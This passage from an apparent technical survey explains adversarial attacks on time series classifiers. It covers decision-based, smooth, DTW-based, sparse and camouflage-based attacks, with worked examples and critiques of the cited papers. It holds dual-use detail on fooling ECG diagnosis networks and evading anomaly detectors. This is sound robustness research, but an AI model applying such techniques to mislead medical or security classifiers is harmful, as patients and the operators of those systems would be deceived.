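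Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks at fixed numbers of queries. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image, for pixel values between 0 and 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Images | Wanted label | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | any wrong one | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
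| MNIST | any wrong one | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | any wrong one | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | any wrong one | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | any wrong one | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | any wrong one | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | a chosen one | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet | a chosen one | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

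HopSkipJump was ahead in every comparison, but on MNIST its lead had almost disappeared by 20,000 queries. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which is closer to the length of a typical UCR series than the other images are. HopSkipJump's advantage on time series may therefore be mostly speed.

The number of queries matters because services limit the rate of queries. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours. A service could also detect someone submitting thousands of nearly identical inputs.

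Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change that crosses the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges to a point where small moves along the boundary no longer bring it closer to the original, assuming a smooth boundary, two labels and exact gradients. There may be several such points, and Chen and colleagues suspect that an arbitrary starting image can leave an attack that aims for a chosen label at a poor one, so the choice of b still matters.

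### Newer attacks and tests on time series

Another group of attacks searches over directions rather than points. For each direction θ from x, let g(θ) be the distance to the boundary. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g. Measuring g takes a full bisection, but comparing two directions can take a single query. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier attack, Sign-OPT, does this by submitting the point in the new direction at the current direction's boundary distance. If that point already has the wrong label, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

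In the worked example, the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) has a distance of 0.833. To test (1.1, 1, 1, 1), the attacker submits the point at distance 0.833 in that direction, which is about (0.447, 0.406, 0.406, 0.406). The point's values sum to 2.56, so the label has changed and the new direction is better.

Xu and colleagues add momentum to this search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the slope of g slightly ahead of the current direction, extrapolating from its earlier steps. A variant also uses gradients from substitute models. They report that their methods need fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *GuidedRay* (2026) studies how to find a good direction when the attacker wants the classifier to output a chosen label, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also tries to reduce the number of queries.

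In theory, these attacks should be much cheaper on short time series than on photographs. Xu and colleagues derive how well an estimate from q random, mutually perpendicular directions matches the true gradient in d dimensions. The average squared cosine of the angle between them is

(1/d) × (1 + (2/π)(q − 1)).

With 96 directions, the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.80 between the estimate and the true gradient for a heartbeat with 96 values, or an angle of about 37°. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the cosine is 0.02, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. The formula assumes that the boundary is flat over the small distance the attack probes.

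Little experimental evidence is available to check this. Wang and colleagues say that Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump can handle time series but are extremely time-consuming, which they attribute to random walking. That explanation fits Boundary Attack better than HopSkipJump, which uses random probes to estimate a direction. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (2024) notes that earlier black-box attacks on time series classifiers had not focused on the number of queries.

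Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested a label-only attack on ten UCR datasets in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DBAR, learns a random distribution of perturbations by trial and error. It rewards perturbations that change the label, and rewards smaller ones more. They targeted the same ResNet design as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues and used the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

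Although BIM has full access to the model, DBAR had a higher attack success rate on six datasets, the same rate on one and a lower rate on three. DBAR's success rate was 100% on ElectricDevices, compared with 58% for BIM, and 20% on ItalyPowerDemand, compared with 4%. These two results suggest that BIM missed some adversarial examples, as it did on PowerCons. DBAR also had a higher rate on DiatomSizeReduction, 41% compared with 0%, but this is weaker evidence because the ResNet had overfitted on that dataset.

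The experiment doesn't show how many queries an attack on a time series needs. Huang and colleagues capped every attack on images at 20,000 queries but removed the cap for time series, and they don't report how many DBAR used. They also ran Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump only on images. They were evidently concerned about finding the first wrong label, since they started the search with noise of standard deviation 80. A real series with a different label would have been a less extreme starting point.

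### A midpoint that resembles neither series

Starting from a real series has its own problem, because interpolation can create shapes that may not occur in the data. Suppose the data contains many series with a single spike, such as x = (0, 0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0, 0). Their midpoint is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a plateau at half the height. If the spikes were further apart, the midpoint would have two half-height bumps instead.

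Interpolation averages measurements at the same time step, whether or not they belong to the same event. Mixing different events distorts the series most around the middle of the line between x and b, and only weakly near its ends. At α = 0.1, the mixture is (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0), which still looks much like x. The distortion is therefore a problem mainly for an attacker who has to go almost halfway to b to cross the decision boundary.

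One remedy is to align the two series before averaging them. The DTW distance between these two spikes is zero because stretching time makes them identical. Averaging them after alignment therefore keeps one spike of full height. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) mentions a weighted form of such averaging as an alternative to ordinary interpolation. However, averaging after alignment can move the spike in time, which may be a large change under the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

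### When the class really changes

The other, more serious difficulty is that the true class must also change somewhere between a normal heartbeat x and a recording b of an infarction. Past that point, the label "infarction" is correct. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an input they call adversarial need not have a wrong label and "might make perfect sense to humans".

The line from x to b contains an adversarial version of x only if the classifier's label changes before the true class does. In the worked example, the classifier's label changes at α = 0.417. If the true class changes at 0.6, every mixture from just above 0.417 up to 0.6 is misclassified and still belongs to x's class. If the true class changes at 0.4, there is no adversarial version of x on this line. The classifier mislabels the mixtures between 0.4 and 0.417, but these belong to b's class, so they would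 be adversarial versions of b.

Bisection can't distinguish these cases, because it uses only the classifier's labels. If a very accurate classifier changed its label almost exactly where an expert would, bisection would return borderline heartbeats rather than errors. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump reduce the problem by moving closer to x, as the photograph of the cat shows. Anyone can check the result for a photograph at a glance, but checking a heartbeat requires a cardiologist.

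The choice of b can also avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues interpolate between two series of the same true class, one of which the classifier already mislabels.

### Native Guide

A counterfactual explanation aims for a real change of class. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) defines it as an altered input that gets a different prediction while staying as close as possible to the original. Formally, this is almost the same as the definition of an adversarial example, but an explanation should show a change that matters in the real world.

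Delaney and colleagues designed one such method for time series, called Native Guide. It works as follows:

1. Find the nearest series in the training set that belongs to another class. This is the guide.
2. Find the stretch of the series that matters most to the classifier's decision.
3. Copy the guide's values for that stretch into the original series.
4. If the label has not changed, lengthen the stretch and try again.

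In the worst case, the stretch grows to cover the whole series and the method returns the guide. Lengthening the stretch one time step at a time takes at most 96 queries for a heartbeat in ECG200. But finding the important stretch requires more than labels, and Delaney and colleagues identified it from the internal weights of an FCN.

Interpolation moves every measurement part of the way to b, while Native Guide moves a few of them all the way. In the worked example, copying only the first value from b gives (1, 0, 0, 0), whose sum of 3 is enough to change the label. This changes one measurement instead of four, but increases the ℓ2 distance from 0.833 to 1 and the ℓ∞ distance from 0.417 to 1.

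Copying avoids half-height plateaus, but it can still produce odd shapes. Copying the second value of (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which has a spike twice as wide as either original spike.

Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on five UCR datasets and compared it with w-CF. That method minimises a weighted sum of the prediction error and the distance to the original, much as the C&W attack does, and the series it generated often contained erratic spikes. The researchers measured plausibility with novelty detectors, which flag series unlike the training data. On ECG200, one detector flagged 16% of the heartbeats from Native Guide and 50% of those from w-CF.

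The advantage depends on the detector and the dataset. On ECG200, another detector flagged nearly equal shares of the two methods' series (26% and 28%). On GunPoint, a third detector flagged slightly more of Native Guide's series than of w-CF's. Delaney and colleagues accept that such detectors are an imperfect measure of plausibility.

An attacker would also like to evade these detectors, but an adversarial example must keep its true label, which a counterfactual explanation need not do. On Coffee, Native Guide replaced the part of the spectrograph that reflects caffeine content, which differs between Arabica and Robusta beans, so the result is a good explanation but a poor adversarial example.

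Copying a few values into a normal heartbeat explains the classifier's decision if the result looks like an infarction to a cardiologist, but produces an adversarial example if the cardiologist still considers it normal. Delaney and colleagues left tests with experts to future work, so it is unclear how many of their altered heartbeats fall into each group.

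## Keeping the change unnoticeable, from 2020

An attacker who wants an altered series to pass as normal needs some idea of which changes people overlook. Researchers have mostly tried making the change smooth, keeping the shape of the series, or changing only a few points, and each approach leads to a different attack.

### Smooth changes

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that an ECG altered by PGD contains square waves that no heart would produce. They designed a smoother attack and showed the results to two clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in March 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. The figures below are from the preprint.

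Their method replaces each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights form a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve that gives nearby time steps more weight. With the simple weights (¼, ½, ¼), a sawtooth (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …) becomes

¼ × (−0.1) + ½ × 0.1 + ¼ × (−0.1) = 0

at its peaks, and likewise at its troughs. A run of equal changes passes through unaltered.

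Smoothing a finished perturbation may therefore erase the part that fooled the classifier. Han and colleagues instead smooth the perturbation during the attack. They take a raw perturbation θ, smooth it with five kernels that span 5 to 19 time steps, and add the average of the five results to the recording. PGD adjusts θ to raise the classifier's loss on the resulting recording. θ starts as the output of 20 ordinary PGD steps, and PGD then takes 40 more steps with smoothing included. Since the weights in each kernel sum to one, smoothing can't push any value past the ℓ∞ budget.

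The target was a 13-layer convolutional network trained on recordings from a 2017 competition. The dataset has 8,528 recordings of about 9 to 60 seconds, labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), another rhythm or noise. The network was 88% accurate on the three rhythm classes. The attack made the network misclassify 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly.

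The two clinicians, a general medical specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, first saw 250 pairs, each an original and its altered version, and judged whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs (98.6%). This is fairly good evidence that the true label survived, although judging whether two similar traces match is easier than diagnosing each one. Han and colleagues also read the 98.6% as the share of altered recordings that the network misdiagnosed, but the clinicians' answers can't establish that.

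The clinicians then tried to pick out the altered recording in each pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right for 95% of 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD and 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack. The heart specialist scored 65% on the smooth pairs, which guessing would achieve less than 0.2% of the time, so the smooth changes were hard to see but not invisible to an expert.

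Han and colleagues also checked whether the altered recordings were rare accidents. They made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5, half the perturbation budget, and smoothing the total change again. The network misclassified all of them. Smoothing with the five kernels reduces independent noise of that size to a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the test is milder than it sounds.

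Pialla and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks*, put smoothness into the loss instead. They wanted to avoid the sawtooth and spikes that earlier attacks left. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, describe the loss as a sum of three terms, which can be written as

μ · M(x + r) + α‖r‖₂ + γ Σ |rₜ₊₁ − rₜ|.

Here r is the perturbation, and M falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. The second term keeps the perturbation small, and the third penalises differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps. μ, α and γ set the weights.

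The third term penalises a sawtooth, which the usual norms do not. The sum is 0.2 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and 1.0 for (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

However, the penalty doesn't distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise. The differences between neighboring values add up to 0.3 for both (0, 0, 0, 0.3) and (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3). A long square wave receives only a small penalty because only its edges count, yet square waves are the artifacts that Han and colleagues wanted to remove.

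Pialla and colleagues report that smooth perturbations are harder to detect by eye. An extended version, *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023), also investigates defences. Dong and colleagues note, however, that the smoothness penalty lowers the attack success rate.

### The shape of a series

A heartbeat that arrives slightly early still has the shape of a heartbeat. DTW is meant to capture this kind of similarity. To compare a series x with a series z, it fills a table whose entry C(i, j) is the cheapest way to align the first i values of x with the first j values of z:

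C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}.

The function d measures the difference between two values, for example |xᵢ − zⱼ|. The table starts with C(1, 1) = d(x₁, z₁), and the minimum covers only entries inside the table. The DTW distance is the entry in the last row and column.

For x = (0, 0, 1, 0) and z = (0, 1, 0, 0), the table is:

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 1 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
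| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DTW distance is 0. The best alignment matches the first two zeros of x with the first zero of z, the spike with the spike, and the last zero of x with the last two zeros of z. The ℓ2 distance is √(1² + 1²) = √2, because it compares each spike with a zero.

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, built an attack that uses dynamic time warping distance. They argue that an ℓp budget can admit series that belong to another class. In WISDM, a dataset of movement recordings, some series from different classes are at most 2 apart in ℓ2 distance. FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the classifier on more than 70% of the series.

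This shows that the budget is loose, but it doesn't show that the attacks produced series that belong to another class. A change of size 2 can point in any direction, and only a few directions lead from one class to another. Wang and colleagues later addressed the same concern with their camouflage coefficient, which compares an altered series with whole classes.

Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that, for the same bound δ, the DTW budget allows every series that the ℓ2 budget allows, and more. DTW uses the alignment with the smallest total distance, and one possible alignment matches each value with the one at the same time step. If d is the squared difference, the DTW distance therefore never exceeds the squared ℓ2 distance.

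Belkhouja and colleagues present it as an advantage that the DTW budget allows more series than the ℓ2 budget, since this gives the attacker more choice. But it weakens their case against ℓ2, because any series of the wrong class inside the ℓ2 budget is also inside the DTW budget. DTW can exclude such series only with a smaller bound. Their plot of one dataset offers some support for that idea, since the classes form tighter clusters under DTW than under Euclidean distance.

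### Attacking along a random alignment

An attack could include the DTW distance in its loss, but this would be slow. For a heartbeat with 96 values, the DTW table has 9,216 entries, and the attack would have to refill it after each of perhaps 1,000 steps.

Belkhouja and colleagues instead choose one alignment path P at random and keep it throughout the attack. They add up d(xᵢ, zⱼ) over the pairs that P matches, at most 191 of them for the heartbeat. The DTW distance is the smallest such sum over all paths, so it can't be larger than the sum along P. If an altered series keeps the sum along P within the bound, its DTW distance is within the bound too.

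The path determines how the attack moves the series. Suppose x is (0, 0, 1, 0) and P is the alignment from the table above. The attack starts with z = x. Although the two series are identical, the distance along P is 2, because P matches the spike in x with the second value of z, which is still 0. Reducing this distance moves the spike in z one step earlier. Another path would move it elsewhere, so an attacker can make several adversarial examples from one series.

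The full loss adds a term that favours a chosen wrong label and a term that rewards Euclidean distance from the original. The second term pushes the attack towards examples that ℓ2 attacks would miss. Belkhouja and colleagues weighted this term and the cost along P at 0.5 each.

With white-box access to a convolutional network, the attack produced the chosen label for every input in all five of the paper's datasets, which range from heart recordings to racket sports. This doesn't show that the changes were unnoticeable, since a large enough change can produce any label.

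A random path near the corners of the table matches one time step with many others, and Belkhouja and colleagues show that it can produce a series unlike the original. They sensibly exclude such paths, but this means the attack relies on a rule as well as on the distance.

DTW is also a poor guide where timing determines the class. Consider two series of three beats:

- (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), with equal gaps
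- (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), with unequal gaps

If two heartbeat series differ only in the length of the gaps between beats, and the gaps contain only zeros, their DTW distance is 0 because DTW can stretch the zeros to fill any gap. But irregular gaps between beats are a main sign of atrial fibrillation, so a DTW budget could allow a real change from a healthy rhythm to a diseased one. Belkhouja and colleagues find the same fault in ℓp budgets.

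### Editing the timing of handwriting

Timing matters less to a reader of handwriting, who sees the ink but not the moment when the pen reached each point. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* exploits this. Its method, AITE, treats a character as a sequence of pen positions and repeats two edits:

1. Insert a new point halfway between two neighbouring points, where the classifier's decision depends least on the input.
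2. Delete the point that most supports the correct label, sparing the two endpoints.

AITE ranks the points in a sequence with Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal responses with their gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to a label. The attack keeps the sequence the same length and stops when the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of edits.

Suppose the pen draws a caret through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0). Inserting (0.5, 0.5) and deleting (3, 1) gives (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0). Both sequences draw the same lines, but the pen position has changed at three of the five time steps, by up to 1 in a coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 would rule out this invisible edit.

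Deleting (2, 2) instead would cut off the tip of the caret. AITE deletes the points that matter most to the classifier, which may include corners, so its edits can still damage a character.

The experiments covered Latin letters, digits and 3,755 Chinese characters. The researchers made the adversarial examples on a small convolutional network and submitted each one once to other networks, including an LSTM and a transformer. Conventional attacks more often fooled the network used to make the examples, but AITE transferred better to the others and preserved the look of the handwriting.

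The method may be less suited to a heartbeat, because inserting a point widens part of the plotted wave and deleting one narrows it.

### Changing a few influential points

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (AAAI conference, 2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues tried to evade a detector rather than a human reader. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal series, and it flagged any series it rebuilt badly.

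On UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, a perturbation evaded the detector only if its ℓ2 norm was below 0.08. Spreading such a small change over a whole series weakens the attack, so the method concentrates it on a few positions.

They overstate the gain somewhat when they calculate that changing one fiftieth of the positions allows each change to be about 50 times as large. If the norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, each change can be only about 7 times as large. A UWave series has 945 values (315 time steps on three axes), so an equal change to every value can be at most 0.08/√945, or about 0.0026. An equal change to one fiftieth of them, about 19 values, can be at most 0.08/√19, or about 0.018.

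Their attack, BlackTreeS, finds the positions by tree search. It divides the series into four regions. One region at a time, it adds a small amount η to every value and records how much the loss for the wanted label changes. It then keeps the regions with the largest effect, up to 20, and divides each into four again. The search ends when the regions are single positions.

BlackTreeS then changes one value at a time by η to estimate the gradient at each chosen position, and alters the series accordingly. If the label hasn't changed, it searches again and adds more positions, up to 100. The attack needs the classifier's scores.

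The search takes on the order of K · D · log_D(T) queries, where K is the number of regions kept, D the number of parts in each division and T the length of the series. For UWave, that is 20 × 4 × log₄(315), or about 330 queries. Testing all 945 values separately would take nearly three times as many.

Testing a region can also miss an important position. If raising one value increases the loss by 0.2 and raising its neighbour reduces it by 0.2, testing both together shows no effect. Ding and colleagues measured how accurately each method identified the 50 most influential positions for a recurrent network. Testing regions was 87.8% accurate, compared with 96.1% for testing values one at a time and 76.4% for randomly changing the whole series at once.

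Ding and colleagues blame the weakness of whole-series estimates on the curved loss of recurrent and attention-based networks. Their example, the function x₁ · x₂, doesn't support this. Its gradient at the point (1, 3) is (3, 1), but estimating it from a single test in the direction (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The same test gives the same wrong answer for the linear function 3x₁ + x₂. The error comes from testing too few directions, whether or not the function is curved.

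The main experiment used 88 UWave test series and eight gesture classes. The attacker had to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label. SPSA and AutoZOOM are black-box attacks from image research that estimate gradients from random changes to the whole input. The table gives percentages, and the averages are over five networks.

| Attack | LSTM fooled | LSTM detected | CNN fooled | CNN detected | Average fooled | Average detected |
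|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (white-box) | 11.4 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 95.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 |
| PGD (white-box) | 21.6 | 27.3 | 58.0 | 95.5 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| Substitute model | 6.8 | 100.0 | 33.0 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 99.8 |
| SPSA | 19.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoZOOM | 19.3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.3 | 91.8 |
| BlackTreeS | 27.3 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 57.5 | 14.3 |

Against the LSTM, BlackTreeS raised the success rate from AutoZOOM's 19.3% to 27.3% and reduced detection from 90.9% to 6.8%. The gain in success is small, from 17 series to 24, and could partly be chance, but the fall in detection, from 80 series to 6, is much too large to be chance.

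The detection rates count all 88 series, including those that failed to fool the LSTM, so they only limit how many attacks could have both fooled the network and escaped the detector. At most 8 AutoZOOM series did both, because the detector caught the other 80. At least 18 BlackTreeS series did, even if all six that the detector caught had fooled the LSTM.

This result evidently depends on which positions are changed as well as how many. When Ding and colleagues changed the same number of positions but chose them at random, the average success rate on UWave fell from 57.5% to 27.5%, and detection rose from 14.3% to 49.8%.

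It is also unclear whether people would overlook these changes, since an autoencoder that measures error over the whole series may fail to detect a visible spike.

### Local changes at high frequency

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, alter a whole stretch of the series because they consider changes to single points too easy to notice.

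Their white-box attack, SFAttack, searches for a shapelet, a short stretch whose presence helps tell the classes apart. For each candidate, it measures the distance to the best-matching part of every training series, then splits the dataset at a distance threshold. The best shapelet is the one whose split most reduces uncertainty about the class.

SFAttack can change every point in the series but concentrates the change in the shapelet. The change to the rest of the series is one tenth as large in ℓ2 norm, so the shapelet receives about 99% of the squared change.

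Gu and colleagues claim to prove that changing the shapelet raises the classifier's loss more than changing the rest of the series, but this isn't true in general. With a small ℓ2 budget, changing one stretch of the series can raise the loss by at most the budget times the size of the gradient there. A shapelet depends on the data, and a network may rely on another part of the series.

The attack then applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the perturbation as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It removes the lowest-frequency waves, transforms the rest back and rescales the result to the perturbation's previous ℓ2 norm. Gu and colleagues reason that people notice a shift in level more easily than a rapid, noise-like oscillation.

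However, filtering can spread a concentrated change over more points. The slowest component is a constant equal to the average of the change. Subtracting it from a change of (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25), which alters every point.

Gu and colleagues report success rates comparable to those of leading attacks with a perturbation about 17.4% smaller in ℓ2 norm. This reduction is modest, and the ℓ2 norm doesn't measure whether anyone can see the change.

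Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, give a further reason to use high frequencies. They modified an existing attack to penalize slow changes and tested it on five networks with the 128 UCR datasets. The average ℓ2 distance of successful examples fell by 30% to 44%, depending on the network, while success rates rose by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Part of the fall may come from having any penalty on the perturbation. A plain ℓ2 penalty did worse on three networks, though, and on the other two it produced smaller changes but far fewer successes.

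This suggests that these classifiers are especially sensitive to rapid local changes. If so, an attacker who keeps the change smooth has to make it larger to get the same wrong label, which fits the lower success rate of attacks that use the smoothness penalty.

### Disturbing the other labels as little as possible

SWAP, the attack that Li and colleagues modified, restricts the classifier's output rather than the shape of the perturbation. Dong and colleagues point out that an attack only has to move the second-ranked label into first place. Raising a randomly chosen label to first place can require a larger change, especially if the classifier assigns that label a very low probability.

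SWAP takes the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two leading labels and sets new targets for them:

- 0.48 × (p₁ + p₂) for the label that was first
- 0.52 × (p₁ + p₂) for the label that was second

All other labels keep their probabilities. If a classifier gives three labels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the targets are 0.432, 0.468 and 0.1. Gradient descent then changes the series to bring the output close to these targets. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

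Σ tᵢ · log(tᵢ/pᵢ),

where tᵢ is the target for label i and pᵢ its current probability. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

The choice of label matters only when there are at least three labels. On a dataset with two, such as ECG200, the second-ranked label is the only wrong one, which leaves just the modest target, similar to the one Karim and colleagues used.

Dong and colleagues tested SWAP against the convolutional network InceptionTime on the UCR archive, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They report a success rate above 50% and an 18% improvement over existing methods.

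They expected a small disturbance of the probabilities to go with a small change to the series, since they had observed that the two tend to rise together. The comparison by Li and colleagues gives this mixed support:

| Network | PGD success | SWAP success | PGD distance | SWAP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 64.8% | 73.6% | 1.325 | 1.060 |
| LSTM-FCN | 63.9% | 72.6% | 1.373 | 1.150 |
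| MACNN | 51.3% | 58.0% | 0.697 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 86.9% | 90.7% | 0.656 | 0.501 |
| TS2V | 50.8% | 65.1% | 1.275 | 1.361 |

SWAP succeeded more often than PGD against every network, but on two of them its successful examples were further from the originals on average. SWAP's averages may include difficult series on which PGD failed. A person looking at the plot can't see the classifier's probabilities, so SWAP helps conceal the attack only where it makes the change to the series smaller or less conspicuous.

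### Three criteria, three different answers

Smoothness, shape and the number of points changed can each favour a different perturbation. Take the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and suppose any of the following changes would fool the classifier. Roughness here means the sum of the differences between neighbouring changes, as in the smoothness penalty.

| Change | Points changed | Roughness | DTW distance | ℓ2 distance |
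|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the spike one step earlier | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Raise the fifth value by 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raise every value by 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.49 |

An attacker who wants a smooth change would raise every value by the same amount. One who measures the change with DTW would move the spike, and one who counts changed points would raise the fifth value. SFAttack's filter would completely remove the first change, because a constant shift has the lowest possible frequency.

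Only the smooth attacks have been tested directly on people. Han and colleagues reported results from two clinicians, and Pialla and colleagues reported a comparison by eye. For DTW, Belkhouja and colleagues relied on distances and plots. Ding and colleagues used an autoencoder, while Gu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues measured distance. *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), an honours thesis at Emory University, includes a reader study of attacks on univariate series.

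The clinicians' results show that smoothing an ordinary PGD attack makes it harder to spot, but not that smooth changes are harder to spot than a shifted wave or a few altered points. The clinicians also had the original recording beside the altered one. A doctor who receives only the altered recording might overlook even a change that stands out when the two are compared.

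## Choosing which samples to attack: TSFool, 2022–2024

A person who can't see the original series can judge an altered one only by whether it looks like others of its class. Wang and colleagues built TSFool around that comparison. They argue that the smallest change that fools the classifier may make the series look like the wrong class, so a slightly larger change in another direction can be harder to notice if the series still looks like its own class.

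TSFool also argues against attacking every test series. A series near the decision boundary needs a smaller change than one far from it, so an attack that has to alter all of them has little control over the size of its changes. The method therefore chooses its targets first.

### The camouflage coefficient

The camouflage coefficient measures how well an altered series x* blends in with its true class. If x* belongs to class i and the classifier labels it j, the coefficient is

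C(x*) = (‖x* − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x* − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ).

Here mᵢ is the centre of class i, the average at each time step of all test series that truly belong to it. The spread dᵢ is the average distance of those series from their centre. The centre mⱼ and spread dⱼ describe class j in the same way. The coefficient divides the relative distance to the true class by the relative distance to the wrong one.

Suppose x* is 3 away from the true centre and 5 away from the wrong one. With equal spreads, the coefficient is 3/5 = 0.6. If the true class has a spread of 4 and the wrong class a spread of 2, it is

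(3/4) / (5/2) = 0.75 / 2.5 = 0.3.

A sample that lies 3 from the centre of a class is unremarkable if the class's members lie 4 from the centre on average, but a sample that lies 5 from the centre is far outside the class if that average is 2.

A lower coefficient means better camouflage. If the coefficient is above 1, the series is relatively closer to the class the classifier mistook it for, so the mistake is no longer surprising and the attack, according to Wang and colleagues, "somewhat fails".

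The smallest change can be the worse choice. For example, suppose each series has two measurements, with the true class centred on (0, 0), the wrong class centred on (8, 0), and equal spreads. The attacker starts from (3, 0). The decision boundary is irregular, and the classifier gives the wrong label to both (5, 0) and (3, 3).

| Altered series | Size of change | Distance to true centre | Distance to wrong centre | Coefficient |
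|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 5.83 | 0.73 |

An attack that minimises the change picks (5, 0), which resembles the wrong class more than its own.

The formula doesn't contain the original series, so a very large change can still score well if it ends near the true centre. Wang and colleagues therefore use the coefficient together with the size of the change. To calculate the coefficient, an attacker needs a set of series with known true labels.

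### When an average misrepresents its class

If the coefficient is below 1, a simple rule that picks the class with the relatively closer centre would pick the true class over the wrong one. The coefficient is therefore only as reliable as that rule, which depends on whether the average of a class represents that class.

Suppose the true class consists of series with one spike, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Their average is the half-height plateau (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Suppose the wrong class consists of real plateaus, (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0). Their average is also (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Since both centres are the same point, the two distances in the formula cancel out, which leaves only the ratio of the spreads:

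C = dⱼ / dᵢ = 0.141 / 0.707 = 0.2.

Every altered series gets this value, except one exactly at the centre, where the formula is undefined. An attacker who turned a spike into the plateau (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0) would score 0.2, which suggests excellent camouflage, even though the series now plainly belongs to the other class.

A milder form of this problem affects any class with several typical shapes or with events at varying times, though real classes rarely coincide this exactly. Aligning the series before averaging would help with timing, and using several centres per class would help with varied shapes. Wang and colleagues used DTW to compare each altered heartbeat with its original, not with the class centres.

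### Two series of the same true class

Minimising the coefficient and the size of the change together would take a lot of computation. TSFool instead looks for a pair of series in the data:

- The vulnerable negative sample is a series that the classifier mislabels although it lies deep within its true class.
- The target positive sample is the nearest series of the same true class that the classifier labels correctly.

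TSFool then moves the target towards the vulnerable sample until the label changes. Wang and colleagues expect the result to be well camouflaged because the vulnerable sample, though wrongly labelled, is close to the centre of its true class. They expect the target to need only a small change because it is the vulnerable sample's nearest correctly labelled neighbour.

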